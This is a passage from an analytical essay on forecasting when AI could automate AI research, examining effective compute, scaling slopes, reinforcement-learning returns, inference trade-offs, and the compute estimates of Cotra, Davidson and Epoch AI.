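The model also leaves out researchers. Adding human researchers changes little. With rough figures for OpenAI, whose staff had been growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute would reduce the growth of horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. But AI that did the work of researchers could increase the supply of research labour enormously. Whitfill and colleagues assume this doesn't happen, so their dates hold only until automated research begins to speed up progress by itself.

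### Human ability

The Redwood Research essay's guess is that each order of magnitude of effective compute adds about 1.2 standard deviations of ability within a profession, "with huge error bars", and also allows three times as many copies of the model and 1.25 times the speed. The exam results of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are only part of the essay's evidence.

| Evidence | Standard deviations per OOM |
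|---|---|
| Exams, GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | about 1 |
| Coding and maths contests, o1-preview to o1 to o3 | about 1 |
| Human brain size and IQ | 2 to 6 |
| The Go program AlphaGo Zero | 2 to 4, perhaps 1 without search |

OpenAI's reasoning models each did about one standard deviation better than the one before on Codeforces, a programming contest site, and AIME, a maths competition. OpenAI said o3 used ten times the compute of o1, and the essay assumes a similar step from o1-preview to o1. These steps are in compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises problems and its developer rewards correct answers. A tenfold increase in that compute may not have the same effect as a tenfold increase in total training compute.

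The estimate from brains works as follows:

1. One standard deviation of brain size is about 12% of brain volume, so a tenfold increase is about 20 standard deviations (1.12²⁰ is roughly 10).
2. A person whose brain is one standard deviation larger has an IQ about 0.3 standard deviations higher on average.
3. If training compute is proportional to brain size, one OOM gives 20 × 0.3, or 6 standard deviations.
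4. If a tenfold larger brain is more like a model with ten times the parameters and ten times the data, it corresponds to two OOMs of compute, which halves the figure to 3.

Nobody has a brain 20 standard deviations larger than average, so this comparison extends a weak correlation far beyond the range of brain sizes it was measured on. The essay notes that genes and ageing may also affect both brain size and IQ. It gives the comparison little weight, but enough to raise its estimate somewhat.

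The estimate for Go comes from a graph of one training run. Between hours 15 and 40, as the total compute used grew a little under threefold, AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the 1,000th-best human to somewhat above the best. That is a gain of about 1.9 standard deviations from less than half an order of magnitude of compute, or roughly 4 standard deviations per order of magnitude. Progress within one run can look misleadingly fast, and the final, larger version seems to have needed more compute to reach the same levels. Go may also be a poor guide to research, because a Go program can create unlimited practice games for itself.

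The compute needed for a given gain in capability depends heavily on the choice of slope. In one of the essay's examples, the median employee at an AI company is 1.5 standard deviations above the average for the wider field, and the best few researchers are 4.5 above it. Closing that gap of 3 standard deviations would take 2.5 OOMs at the essay's preferred rate, but only half an OOM at the highest rate in the table. It would take up to 9 OOMs if the best guide is the exam with the slowest improvement, where scores rose by 0.5 standard deviations over as much as 1.5 OOMs.

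Even the human ranking has no natural scale, because equal steps in standard deviations change rank by different factors. In a field of two million people, someone one standard deviation above the median ranks about 300,000th, someone three above ranks 2,700th and someone four above ranks 63rd. Moving from three to four improves a person's rank 43-fold, while moving from the median to one improves it only about threefold. Redwood Research also considers a model in which each OOM improves rank 20-fold, which predicts slower progress near the top of a profession than 1.2 standard deviations per OOM. Redwood prefers standard deviations overall, but thinks rank may be more accurate around the level of the best humans, where it expects AI to automate research.

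### From exams and coding tasks to research

A slope measured on exams or short software tasks applies to research only if research ability improves at the same rate. That is doubtful, because exams and software tasks usually have answers that a computer can check, which makes it easier for developers to train models on similar problems. A researcher, by contrast, has to choose a question and decide whether a surprising result is a discovery or a bug, and sometimes has to wait weeks to find out.

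Research also requires several skills, and the slowest to improve can limit overall progress. Suppose a model succeeds 12% of the time both at writing the code for an experiment and at choosing an experiment worth running. If each OOM adds 2 to its log-odds of success at coding but only 0.5 at choosing, it will reach 50% at coding after one OOM and at choosing after four. A forecaster who measured only coding would predict that the model reaches 50% at both skills three OOMs too early.

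The extrapolation could also underestimate AI's effect on research. Redwood Research thinks that the best AI researchers contribute far more than the median ones, so a modest rise in ability could bring a large rise in output. A company also doesn't need a model that is good at everything if people can cover its weaknesses, although that would not be full automation.

Better evidence would come from an experiment like the one on Llama and Qwen, but with research as the task. A developer would train a family of models with the same methods and data over at least three OOMs of compute. Researchers would give each model open questions from unpublished projects, and other researchers would judge the results without knowing which model or person had produced them. The experimenters would first choose the unit of success, then fit a line to the smaller models' results and use it to predict the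 largest model's result. If the prediction held, and the slope matched the one for exams or software tasks in more than one family, forecasters would have a reason to use those easier tests in place of research tasks.

The smaller models would need to succeed at least occasionally, because scores that are all zero show no trend to extrapolate. Breaking projects into parts could help, but only if success on the parts predicted success on the whole. The experiment would also have to test whether equal gains on its scale lead to equal gains in how fast a laboratory makes discoveries. None of the studies of time horizons, exams or benchmarks described here tested that.

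## Can reasoning training, inference compute and tools be counted on the same axis?

Effective compute, as defined so far, describes a training run. Much of the improvement since GPT-4 came after such runs, when developers trained models to reason, gave them tools and let them reason at greater length before answering. Aschenbrenner left these "unhobbling" gains off his graph because he found them hard to convert into OOMs. A forecaster who wants to include them has to estimate how many OOMs of effective compute would produce the same improvement.

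### The compute equivalent of an enhancement

A post-training enhancement is a change that improves a model's performance after pretraining, the main training run. An enhancement can be converted into pretraining compute using its compute-equivalent gain, which is how much more pretraining would be needed to match it on a chosen task. Davidson and colleagues tried to estimate this gain for fourteen enhancements, usually by comparing a small enhanced model with a larger model that it outperformed.

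Toolformer, for example, is a model with 6.7 billion parameters that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which had about 20 times as much training compute, on tests of facts, maths and dates, so on these tests the tools were equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold. The tools did not significantly improve its translation, although one of them was a translator.

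Other enhancements varied as much from task to task.

| Enhancement | A task with a large gain | A task with a small gain |
|---|---|---|
| Tools (Toolformer) | Over 20× on facts, maths and dates | None on translation |
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26× on a set of language tests | About 2× on questions about everyday physics |
| Further training on carefully cleaned science text | About 1,700× on competition maths | About 5× on school maths |
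| Training on human instructions and ratings | Over 3,900× at following instructions | None on many language tests |

Most of the enhancements gave gains of more than 5 times on some benchmark, and some gave more than 20. Situational Awareness summarises this as typical gains of 5 to 30 times on many benchmarks, which is a fair rough average but hides how much the gains vary. The models date from 2020 to 2023, so the figures are now mostly of historical interest, but the reason the gains vary still matters.

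An enhancement's compute equivalent depends on how much pretraining helps with the task. If each OOM of pretraining adds 10 points to a score, an enhancement that adds 20 points is worth 2 OOMs. If each OOM adds only 2 points, the same enhancement is worth 10 OOMs, a factor of ten billion. If pretraining adds nothing, no amount of it matches the enhancement. A huge compute equivalent may therefore mean only that more pretraining does little for that task. When Davidson and colleagues added a vote among many answers to the cleaned science text, their estimate of the compute equivalent for competition maths rose to 1.2 million. They consider some of these figures implausibly high.

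Some abilities have no finite compute equivalent. One group connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment, and the resulting system could plan and carry out the synthesis of several chemicals. A model that only produces text can't move a liquid from one flask to another, however much text its developer trains it on. Davidson and colleagues give no compute equivalent for many systems of this kind and suggest comparing such systems with each other instead.

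For automated research, it is probably best to give every model the same tools and plot the performance of the whole system against training compute, because an AI researcher has to run code and experiments. The forecast then applies to models with those tools, and the tools don't need a value in OOMs. This doesn't completely solve the problem, because larger models often get more out of the same tools and prompts. The trend line may therefore be steeper for models with tools than for models without them.

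### Exchanging training compute for inference compute

Inference compute is the compute used to run a trained model. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how well inference compute can replace training compute in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 programs with the AlphaZero method, which combines a neural network with a search through possible moves and replies. Jones then varied the search size from 1 to 512 positions on a 9 × 9 board.

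A program with ten times the training compute played as well with a fifteenth of the search compute. Log 15 is about 1.2, so 1.2 OOMs of inference compute had the same effect as 1 OOM of training compute. If this rate held everywhere, we could divide the OOMs of inference compute by 1.2 and add the result to log E.

Even in Hex, the trade-off between training and inference compute doesn't hold everywhere. As the search grew, each program's strength followed an S-shaped curve and levelled off. The search covered 1 to 512 positions, a range of only 2.7 OOMs, worth at most about 2.3 OOMs of training. When Aschenbrenner imagined 4 OOMs more thinking for language models, he was extrapolating beyond both the range of the experiment and Hex itself.

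Inference compute can similarly replace training compute in language models when a computer can check their answers. AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, writes thousands of candidate programs and discards those that fail the example tests. In the results Davidson and colleagues collected, a version with 300 million parameters and a million candidates beat a version with 9 billion parameters and 1,000 candidates. The larger version took about 100 times as much compute to train, so 3 OOMs more candidates replaced at least 2 OOMs of training compute.

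Even here, the exchange rate depends on whether we count candidates or FLOP. Each candidate from the smaller model takes about a thirtieth as much compute, so the smaller model's total inference compute was only about 33 times as large, or 1.5 OOMs. One OOM of training is therefore worth at most 1.5 OOMs of candidates, or 0.75 OOMs of inference compute. Both figures rely on the example tests. Few research questions come with such tests, so if a model proposes a million hypotheses, someone still has to find the good one.

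The exchange rate also changes with the difficulty of the task. The AI Futures forecasters cite METR's tests, in which GPT-4o levelled off at tasks of around ten minutes however much text it wrote, while GPT-5 could do tasks of more than two hours. Some amount of extra thinking could let GPT-4o match GPT-5 on a five-minute task, but no practical amount would on a two-hour one. Since research projects take much longer than two hours, a fixed exchange rate taken from easier tasks could badly overstate how much extra thinking would help an older model do research.

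### Returns to reinforcement learning

Developers teach models to reason at length mainly through reinforcement learning (RL). In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that this training gives poor returns. Ord estimates from OpenAI's published results that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference compute takes 10,000 times as much RL compute. One order of magnitude of inference compute would then be worth two orders of magnitude of RL compute.

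The estimate for RL comes from the maths contest AIME. According to *How well does RL scale?*, the LessWrong version of the essay, 100 times as much RL compute raised o1's score from about 33% to 66%. A second graph, extending to o3, shows a rise from about 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude, or roughly 15 points for each.

Ord's other argument is that OpenAI could make such large increases in RL compute because it started from a very small amount, and that it can't repeat them for long. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek used only 3.75% as much compute on RL for its model R1-Zero as on pretraining. Suppose a developer starts from that ratio, leaves pretraining unchanged and repeatedly increases RL compute tenfold.

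| RL compute | RL as a share of pretraining | Total training compute (pretraining = 1) | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3.75% | 1.04 | |
| 10× | 37.5% | 1.38 | 1.3× |
| 100× | 375% | 4.75 | 3.5× |
| 1,000× | 3,750% | 38.5 | 8.1× |

The first tenfold increase in RL compute adds only 0.12 OOMs to total training compute, and the third adds 0.91. If all three raise capability equally, the first looks like a large improvement in algorithmic efficiency, because capability rose while total compute hardly changed. Most of that apparent gain is gone by the third. A forecaster who measures the efficiency multiple A while RL is still a small share of training compute, and extrapolates its growth, will predict too much progress. Ord expects most further gains from RL to come from longer reasoning, which costs money every time someone uses the model.

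One reply is that Ord's exchange rate describes the methods OpenAI used for o1 and o3, and developers have every reason to find better ones. Khatri and colleagues provide evidence for this. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) comparing methods, and described each with the formula

R = R₀ + (M − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of problems solved, R₀ its starting value, M the ceiling it approaches, and C the RL compute. C_mid is the compute that gives half of the possible gain from R₀ to M, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, the model achieves 91% of that gain at ten times C_mid and 99% at a hundred times.

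Better methods changed the model's performance ceiling as well as how fast it improved. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, so the 10,000 figure is not fixed. But with any one method, returns still shrink as the model nears its ceiling, which supports Ord's view that developers can't rely on simply adding more of the same training.

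It's also hard to separate RL from inference in the way Ord's comparison requires. A model can use a long chain of reasoning well partly because RL taught it to, so some of the benefit that Ord credits to inference comes from training. AIME scores also can't exceed 100%, so a model at 88% has little left to gain there, though it might still be improving at harder problems. That ceiling doesn't explain the slow rise between 33% and 66%. Ord's point about the low starting base seems arithmetically sound to me, but the two-to-one rate is a rough estimate from a few graphs.

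Two experiments tested how far these curves extend. Khatri and colleagues fitted theirs to the first half of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours and closely predicted the second half, using new problems of the same type as the training problems. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen model on maths, fitted curves to its scores, and continued training to nearly twice the compute. The curves predicted maths scores well but were less reliable for coding and planning. A straight line in log compute and a curve with a ceiling fitted the early data almost equally well, and which one predicted better depended on the mix of training problems. A factor of two is only 0.3 OOMs, so neither experiment provides much evidence about the next few OOMs.

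Cheng and colleagues also found that, on several maths tests, RL made their models solve more problems at the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts. A forecaster would therefore give this training a compute equivalent above 1 if they allowed one attempt, but below 1 if they allowed 1,024. On a planning task that the original Qwen model rarely solved, however, RL on maths improved both measures, raising success from 3.8% to 9.9% at the first attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts.

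Some evidence suggests that pretraining and RL can share an axis under controlled conditions. In experiments on chess, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that a model's pretraining loss predicts its performance after RL. Better pretraining therefore improves performance after RL, although its returns diminish there too. Every chess move can be checked exactly, so this finding may not apply to research.

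### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and the stronger GPT-5 that August. GPT-5 used less training compute, probably because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Transformer's news article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that training compute had grown by roughly two OOMs between earlier GPT generations, and that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the trend.

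Pretraining still seemed to be improving models. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* estimates the benefit of pretraining from eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, and its scores were on or above the resulting trend. Developers had found cheaper ways to improve their models. Epoch AI's Josh You told Transformer he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

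On a graph of capability against physical training compute, GPT-5 is therefore above and to the left of GPT-4.5, so no rising line passes through both. On a graph against effective compute, GPT-5 would be to the right if A rose by a larger factor than C fell. If GPT-5 used half as much physical compute, A would need to have more than doubled in six months. Better data, better pretraining methods and more RL could all have contributed, but public information doesn't show how much each did.

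The AI Futures model puts the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at about 10,000 times the effective compute, or 4 OOMs. If GPT-4.5 took about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, and GPT-5 took less than GPT-4.5, physical compute supplied less than 1 OOM. More than 3 OOMs must then have come from A in the 2.4 years between the two releases, a gain of at least 18 times a year.

This rate is much higher than the factor of 3 a year from historical language models. It is within Epoch AI's range of 2 to 50, which includes training after the main run, but above its best guess of 10. At 10 times a year, A would have supplied 2.4 OOMs and the total would have been less than 3.4. So 10,000 is possible, but the independent estimates don't confirm it.

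### When effective compute is inferred from performance

The AI Futures model doesn't get its figure by adding up chips and algorithms. It infers effective compute from time horizon. In its simplest form, the calculation turns the forecasting equation around:

log E = (capability − a) / b

Suppose capability is the logarithm of the time horizon, b is 0.5, and the best models of four successive years have horizons of 1, 10, 15 and 1,500 minutes. Measured from the first model, their effective compute is 0, 2, 2.4 and 6.4 OOMs. If we plot capability against these values, all four points fall on a straight line. This would happen with any horizons, because we calculated each model's effective compute from its capability.

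A straight line drawn this way is not evidence that capability depends on effective compute. If GPT-5's capability was used to calculate that it matches a model with 10,000 times GPT-4's effective compute, that match can't confirm the line. With the slope that Whitfill and colleagues measured in the Llama and Qwen models, a gain of 4 OOMs is just another way of saying that a model can do tasks about 65 times as long.

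Forecasters can reply that the line doesn't have to be an empirical discovery, as long as effective compute grows steadily. It might do so even if they can observe it only through performance. Developers have moved from larger models to better data and then to RL, and capability has kept rising. Whether the inferred effective compute grew at a constant rate over those years is an empirical question. In the made-up example above, it grew by 2, 0.4 and 4 OOMs, which is too uneven to extrapolate.

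This reply is reasonable, but it turns the forecast into an extrapolation of capability over time. Suppose the logarithm of the time horizon grows by 0.5 a year. With b at 0.45, effective compute grows by 1.1 OOMs a year. With b at 0.9, it grows by 0.56 OOMs a year, but the number of OOMs needed to reach any target horizon also halves. The arrival date is therefore the same, and the OOMs have no effect on it.

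They start to matter when one of the inputs changes. If physical compute has been growing by 0.5 OOMs a year and slows to 0.25, while algorithmic progress continues as before, the growth of log horizon falls by 23% with b at 0.45 and by 45% with b at 0.9. The forecaster then has to estimate b from something other than the historical trend, such as a family of models that use the same methods but different amounts of compute. The same problem arises if RL has been giving a temporary boost from its low base, because we can't infer from a steady past rate what will happen when that boost ends. Developers may find another source of improvement, as they have before.

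A developer could also test the inferred increase in effective compute directly. The AI Futures model defines effective compute by how much training compute present-day methods would need to match a given model. If GPT-5's methods are the reference, a 10,000-fold increase from GPT-4 to GPT-5 implies that those methods could match GPT-4's time horizon with a ten-thousandth of GPT-5's training compute. If GPT-4 used as much compute as Epoch AI's highest estimate, and GPT-5 used less than ten times that, the small model would need less than 4 × 10²² FLOP, which is at most about an eighth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3. A developer could afford this test, but would have to avoid training the small model on a larger model's outputs. If the small model needed 100 times more compute than predicted, the increase from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would be 2 orders of magnitude instead of 4.

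## How far away is automated research if the distance is anchored on the brain or the economy?

No model has yet done all the work of an AI researcher, but human brains already do it, and we can estimate how much computation a brain performs. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) turned several estimates of this kind into estimates of training compute. Transformative AI (TAI) would change the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did, which Cotra takes to mean raising world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. This is a broader target than automated research, which could arrive earlier.

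### From brains to training compute

Cotra assumes that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Over a billion seconds, or about 32 years, it would perform 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra bases her "lifetime anchor" on this total, which she multiplies by about 1,000 because AI learns less efficiently than people. GPT-3, for example, trained on about as much text as a person could read in 100 lifetimes.

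The evolution anchor counts the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons. Cotra estimates that this period lasted 10¹⁶ seconds, that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, and that the typical one had a nervous system like a worm's, performing 10⁴ FLOP per second. Multiplying the three numbers gives 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Her other anchors assume a model that performs 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of thought at human speed, ten times as much as a brain, and estimate how much training it would need:

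training FLOP = F × H × n

F is the FLOP per second of the model's experience, H is the horizon length (how many seconds the model must work on each training example), and n is the number of examples, which grows with the number of parameters. A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback almost at once, but one learning to run a research project might have to work for months before anyone could tell how well it had done.

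| Anchor | Assumption | Median training FLOP with 2020 algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1,000 times one brain's computation up to age 32 | 10²⁸ |
| Neural network, short horizon | About 30 seconds per example | 10³¹ |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and about 5 years per example | 3 × 10³³ |
| Neural network, medium horizon | About 9 hours per example | 3 × 10³⁴ |
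| Neural network, long horizon | About a year per example | 10³⁸ |
| Evolution | As much computation as all animal brains in our evolutionary history | 10⁴¹ |

The lifetime figure is 10²⁸ instead of 10²⁷ because Cotra corrected for what companies had already tried. She argues that if 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP were enough, some company would probably have paid for it already. She therefore rules out anything below 10²³ FLOP, which is roughly what DeepMind used to train its StarCraft-playing program AlphaStar, and lowers the probability of values up to 10²⁷. This removes about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and very little from most of the other anchors.

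Horizon length alone changes the neural-network estimate by 7 OOMs, and Cotra calls it her biggest source of uncertainty. Short examples may be enough if a model that learns to predict text can apply most of what it learns to longer tasks. But if 1% of the examples must last a year, the average example lasts at least 3.65 days, about 10,000 times as long as a 30-second one, and the long examples account for nearly all of the training compute. This matters a great deal for research, where projects often take months.

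Cotra combines the anchors into one probability distribution and gives most of the weight to the three neural-network anchors. She is sceptical of the genome anchor because it requires a model with very few parameters for the amount of computation it performs, and researchers were not building anything like that. She also gives a probability of about 10% that the compute requirement is higher than even the evolution anchor's estimate.

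The resulting estimates vary widely. The highest and lowest medians are 13 OOMs apart, and Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, complain that the combined distribution spans more than 20 OOMs. If effective compute grew by one OOM a year, a 13-OOM gap would separate a forecast of 2030 from one of 2043.

All these figures are in FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Cotra asks how much compute researchers would have needed if they had used 2020 methods and had two to five years to design the training run. This keeps the target fixed as algorithms improve. If algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3 each year, six years of progress would lower a requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP by 2.9 OOMs, to about 10³² with 2026 algorithms. At a factor of 10 each year, the requirement would fall to 10²⁹.

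### Does the brain tell us what learning needs?

A brain's speed shows how much computation thinking takes, but a forecaster needs to know how much learning takes. Babies may be born with some grasp of faces, language and physics, so the lifetime anchor may leave out much of the work that made a brain good at learning. The evolution anchor includes that work, but it also includes the computation done by the nervous systems of vast numbers of worms, which an engineer might not need to repeat in full. Engineers also often solve problems differently from nature, as they did with flight.

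Cotra in effect replies with a wide distribution. She doesn't claim that any one anchor is right, and she has reasons for thinking the lifetime anchor is too low and the evolution anchor is probably high enough. A wide distribution can account for uncertainty about how much compute is needed, but not for the possibility that the methods of 2020 lacked an idea that no amount of compute could replace, or that developers had no suitable data or simulated worlds for using 10³⁸ FLOP. Tom Davidson, who built on Cotra's work, lists among the limitations of his own model that it assumes neither problem exists.

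Barnett and Besiroglu also complain that biological anchors are hard to test. The anchors predict when AI will reach human level but usually nothing before that, so we can't check them against existing models.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* says that forecasts based on the brain have a surprisingly good record. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each used estimates of the brain's computing power to predict human-level AI in the late 2020s, which now looks far more reasonable than it did then. But Hans Moravec used the same kind of argument in 1988 to predict it for 2010, then moved the date to 2040 in 1999. The record is better evidence that compute matters than it is for any particular number of FLOP.

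### From a fifth of the economy to all of it

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) measures a different distance, from AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that can readily perform essentially all of them as well as a human professional. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority.

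Davidson acknowledges that the choice of 20% is fairly arbitrary. AI might reach 5% by succeeding at a single activity such as driving, and by 50% it might already have transformed the economy. AI that could do 20% of cognitive work could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. In 2023, Davidson thought AI could automate less than 1% of cognitive work.

Davidson's best guess is that going from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating 100% takes 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more effective compute, though he considers anything from 1 to 8 plausible. He estimates that, with 2020 algorithms, the 20% level would take 10³² FLOP and full automation 10³⁶. The 10³⁶ figure comes from Cotra's distribution, with one OOM added because doing every cognitive task is harder than transforming the economy.

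These 4 OOMs run from the 20% level to full automation, not from existing models. When Davidson wrote, the largest training run in his comparison had used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. On his figures, that was 7.5 OOMs short of the 20% level and 11.5 short of full automation. At one OOM a year, someone who counted only the last 4 would expect full automation 7.5 years too early. Aschenbrenner's 5 OOMs start from GPT-4, so they aren't directly comparable to Davidson's 4.

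### How Davidson gets from 11.5 OOMs to 4

The 20% level must lie between the models of 2023 and full automation, so the gap from that level to full automation can't be larger than 11.5 OOMs. (Davidson's summary gives this limit as 7.5, which seems to be a slip, since 7.5 is the distance from the 2023 models to 10³² FLOP.) Davidson then judges that a model 300 times larger than those of 2023, at about 10²⁷ FLOP, still couldn't readily do 20% of cognitive work, which lowers the limit to 9 OOMs.

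To narrow it further, he uses several rough comparisons. Some of them favour a small gap:

- **Brain size.** Davidson uses the same link between brain size and IQ as Redwood Research. From about 5 more IQ points for a 10% larger brain, he gets about 120 for one ten times larger, which he thinks would be enough to cross the gap. That corresponds to 2 OOMs of training compute, or 1 OOM if training compute grows only in proportion to brain size.
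- **Partial automation.** Companies may have to reorganise a whole job before AI can take over part of it. AI that could readily do 20% of the work might then need to be almost as capable as AI that could do all of it.

Others favour a large one:

- **Past models.** Davidson compares GPT-2 with GPT-3, which he says took about 300 times as much compute, and guesses that crossing the gap would take two improvements of that size, or 5 OOMs.
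- **Benchmarks.** Language models seemed likely to solve some benchmarks about 4 OOMs before others, and jobs vary more than benchmarks do.
- **Horizon length.** If examples lasting 10 seconds are enough for the first 20% of tasks but the hardest tasks need examples lasting a month, the gap is more than 5 OOMs.
- **Uneven abilities.** AI may be much better than people at some tasks and much worse at others. A fairly limited system could then do 20% of the work long before any system could do the rest.

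Davidson settles on 4 OOMs because less than 2 seems to conflict with how models have improved and with their uneven abilities, while much more than 5 seems to conflict with the evidence from brains. None of these arguments is strong. Davidson himself says the brain comparison means extrapolating "heroically". The comparison with GPT models relies on a guess that two jumps would be enough. With Epoch AI's figure of 75 times for the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two jumps would be 3.75 OOMs instead of 5.

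The 4 OOMs are therefore a reasonable compromise between weak arguments, and the range of 1 to 8 OOMs is more informative. Both figures are for automating the whole economy. Davidson assumes that research on AI software and hardware is somewhat easier to automate, so AI might already do 40% of that research by the time it can do 20% of all cognitive work. If so, automated research needs less than 10³⁶ FLOP, but the brain anchor doesn't indicate how much less.

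Davidson thinks that letting models think for longer could also reduce the training compute needed for full automation by 1 to 3 OOMs, or more. He calculates that a developer able to train a model with 10³⁶ FLOP would have enough compute to run about 10 trillion copies of it, so the developer might do better to train a smaller model and let it think for longer.

### How partial automation speeds up the rest

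The 20% level matters to Davidson because AI that does part of the research could speed up the remainder. He writes effective compute in the largest training run as

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Software here is the efficiency multiple A, and the product of the other two terms is physical compute. At each step, his model looks up what share of tasks AI can do with the current effective compute. It then calculates how much faster software, chips and the economy improve as a result, and uses the new values in the next step.

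Suppose AI automates half of all tasks. Twice as many people can then work on each remaining task, so output at least doubles. AI can also do far more of its own half than people did. In the model, this raises output by at most another factor of four, because the tasks that people still do hold back the rest. Automating a share x of tasks multiplies output by between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³. For x = 20%, that is between 1.25 and 1.95 times, and for 75%, between 4 and 64 times. The power of 3 comes from Davidson's guess about how much the remaining tasks hold back progress. The same calculation applies to research, although a shortage of equipment or of compute for experiments can also limit the gain there.

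In his simpler calculation, crossing 4 OOMs takes about 8 years without help from AI. His full model, which includes that help, gives about 5 years on his best guesses and a median of 3 years across 10,000 simulations. The simulations also use a smaller gap, with a median of 3.3 OOMs, because he excludes combinations of assumptions that imply AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research.

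If we keep the requirement for full automation at 10³⁶ FLOP but widen the gap, this feedback makes full automation arrive earlier. A wider gap puts the 20% level closer to present models, so AI begins to speed up research sooner.

The result depends on how difficulty is spread across tasks, which Davidson assumes rather than measures. His model applies a fixed rule to the compute gap between automating 20% and 100% of tasks to place all the other levels, including those below 20%. With his best guesses, AI can do 5% of tasks at about 10³⁰·⁶ FLOP. If we learned that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more compute than he thought, full automation would take 10³⁹ FLOP, while 20% would still take 10³². The rule would then lower the 5% level to 10²⁹·⁵, even though we had learned nothing new about easy tasks. The model's surge of investment, which begins when AI can do 6% of tasks, would also come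 earlier.

Davidson can fairly reply that partial automation should speed up research under many different spreads, and that any model has to assume one because nobody has measured how much compute each task takes. This supports the general argument, but the exact dates still depend on the spread assumed. The spread could also be very uneven, so that one new idea takes AI from 20% of tasks to 100% almost at once. He puts about a 6% chance on some kind of substantial jump around the human level, and his overall forecast gives more probability to a very fast transition than the model does.

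### Bounding the requirement with a scaling law

Epoch AI's "direct approach" tries to avoid the brain altogether. Barnett and Besiroglu start from the idea that if an expert can't tell a model's work from a human professional's, the model must be at least as competent. They then use a scaling law to calculate how much compute it would take to produce text that passes this test:

1. Use the Chinchilla scaling law to find the reducible loss at a given amount of training compute.
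2. Treat the reducible loss as the average evidence, per token, that the text came from the model instead of a person.
3. Calculate how many tokens an ideal judge would need to be, say, 90% sure which it was.
4. Multiply by a "slowdown factor", because human judges notice less than an ideal one.
5. Find the amount of compute at which this number is as large as the length of the work to be automated.

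At 10³⁵ FLOP, for example, the scaling law gives a reducible loss of about 0.004. An ideal judge would then need about 400 tokens to be 90% sure whether a model or a human wrote the text. A human judge who needs 53 times as many, the median in Epoch AI's *direct approach interactive model*, would have to read more than 20,000 tokens, while an average scientific paper has about 5,600.

This gives only a soft upper bound, because a model can be competent without imitating people. A Go program can beat a professional while playing moves that no professional would choose, and developers may find ways to automate research that take less compute than copying human text. Epoch AI therefore takes the distance in OOMs from 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the largest training run of 2023, to the upper bound and multiplies it by five-sevenths. A bound of 10³⁵ FLOP becomes an estimate of about 10³² FLOP. The five-sevenths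 is a judgement and does not come from the scaling law.

Matthew Barnett's own view in Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (2023) is that fewer than 10³⁵ FLOP with 2022 algorithms would probably be enough to generate text longer than a scientific paper that readers can barely distinguish from a human's. His central estimate for transformative AI is 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of about 3 orders of magnitude. He counts AI as transformative once world output or energy use rises 30% above its previous yearly peak within a year, or once fewer than a billion people remain alive.

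These figures are hard to compare because they assume different algorithms. The last column below converts them to the same algorithms, assuming that algorithmic efficiency triples each year.

| Estimate | Target | Training FLOP | Algorithms | Training FLOP with 2020 algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, lowest to highest median | Transformative AI | 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ | 2020 | 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ |
| Davidson | 20% of cognitive tasks | 10³² | 2020 | 10³² |
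| Davidson | All cognitive tasks | 10³⁶ | 2020 | 10³⁶ |
| Barnett, upper bound | Text like a human's, at the length of a paper | under 10³⁵ | 2022 | under 10³⁶ |
| Barnett, central estimate | Transformative AI | 10³² | 2023 | 3 × 10³³ |

Barnett's central estimate seems to be 4 OOMs below Davidson's figure for full automation. Three years of algorithmic progress account for 1.4 of those OOMs, and Davidson's harder target accounts for about 1 more, by his own adjustment. The remaining difference of about 1.6 OOMs is small compared with either forecaster's uncertainty.

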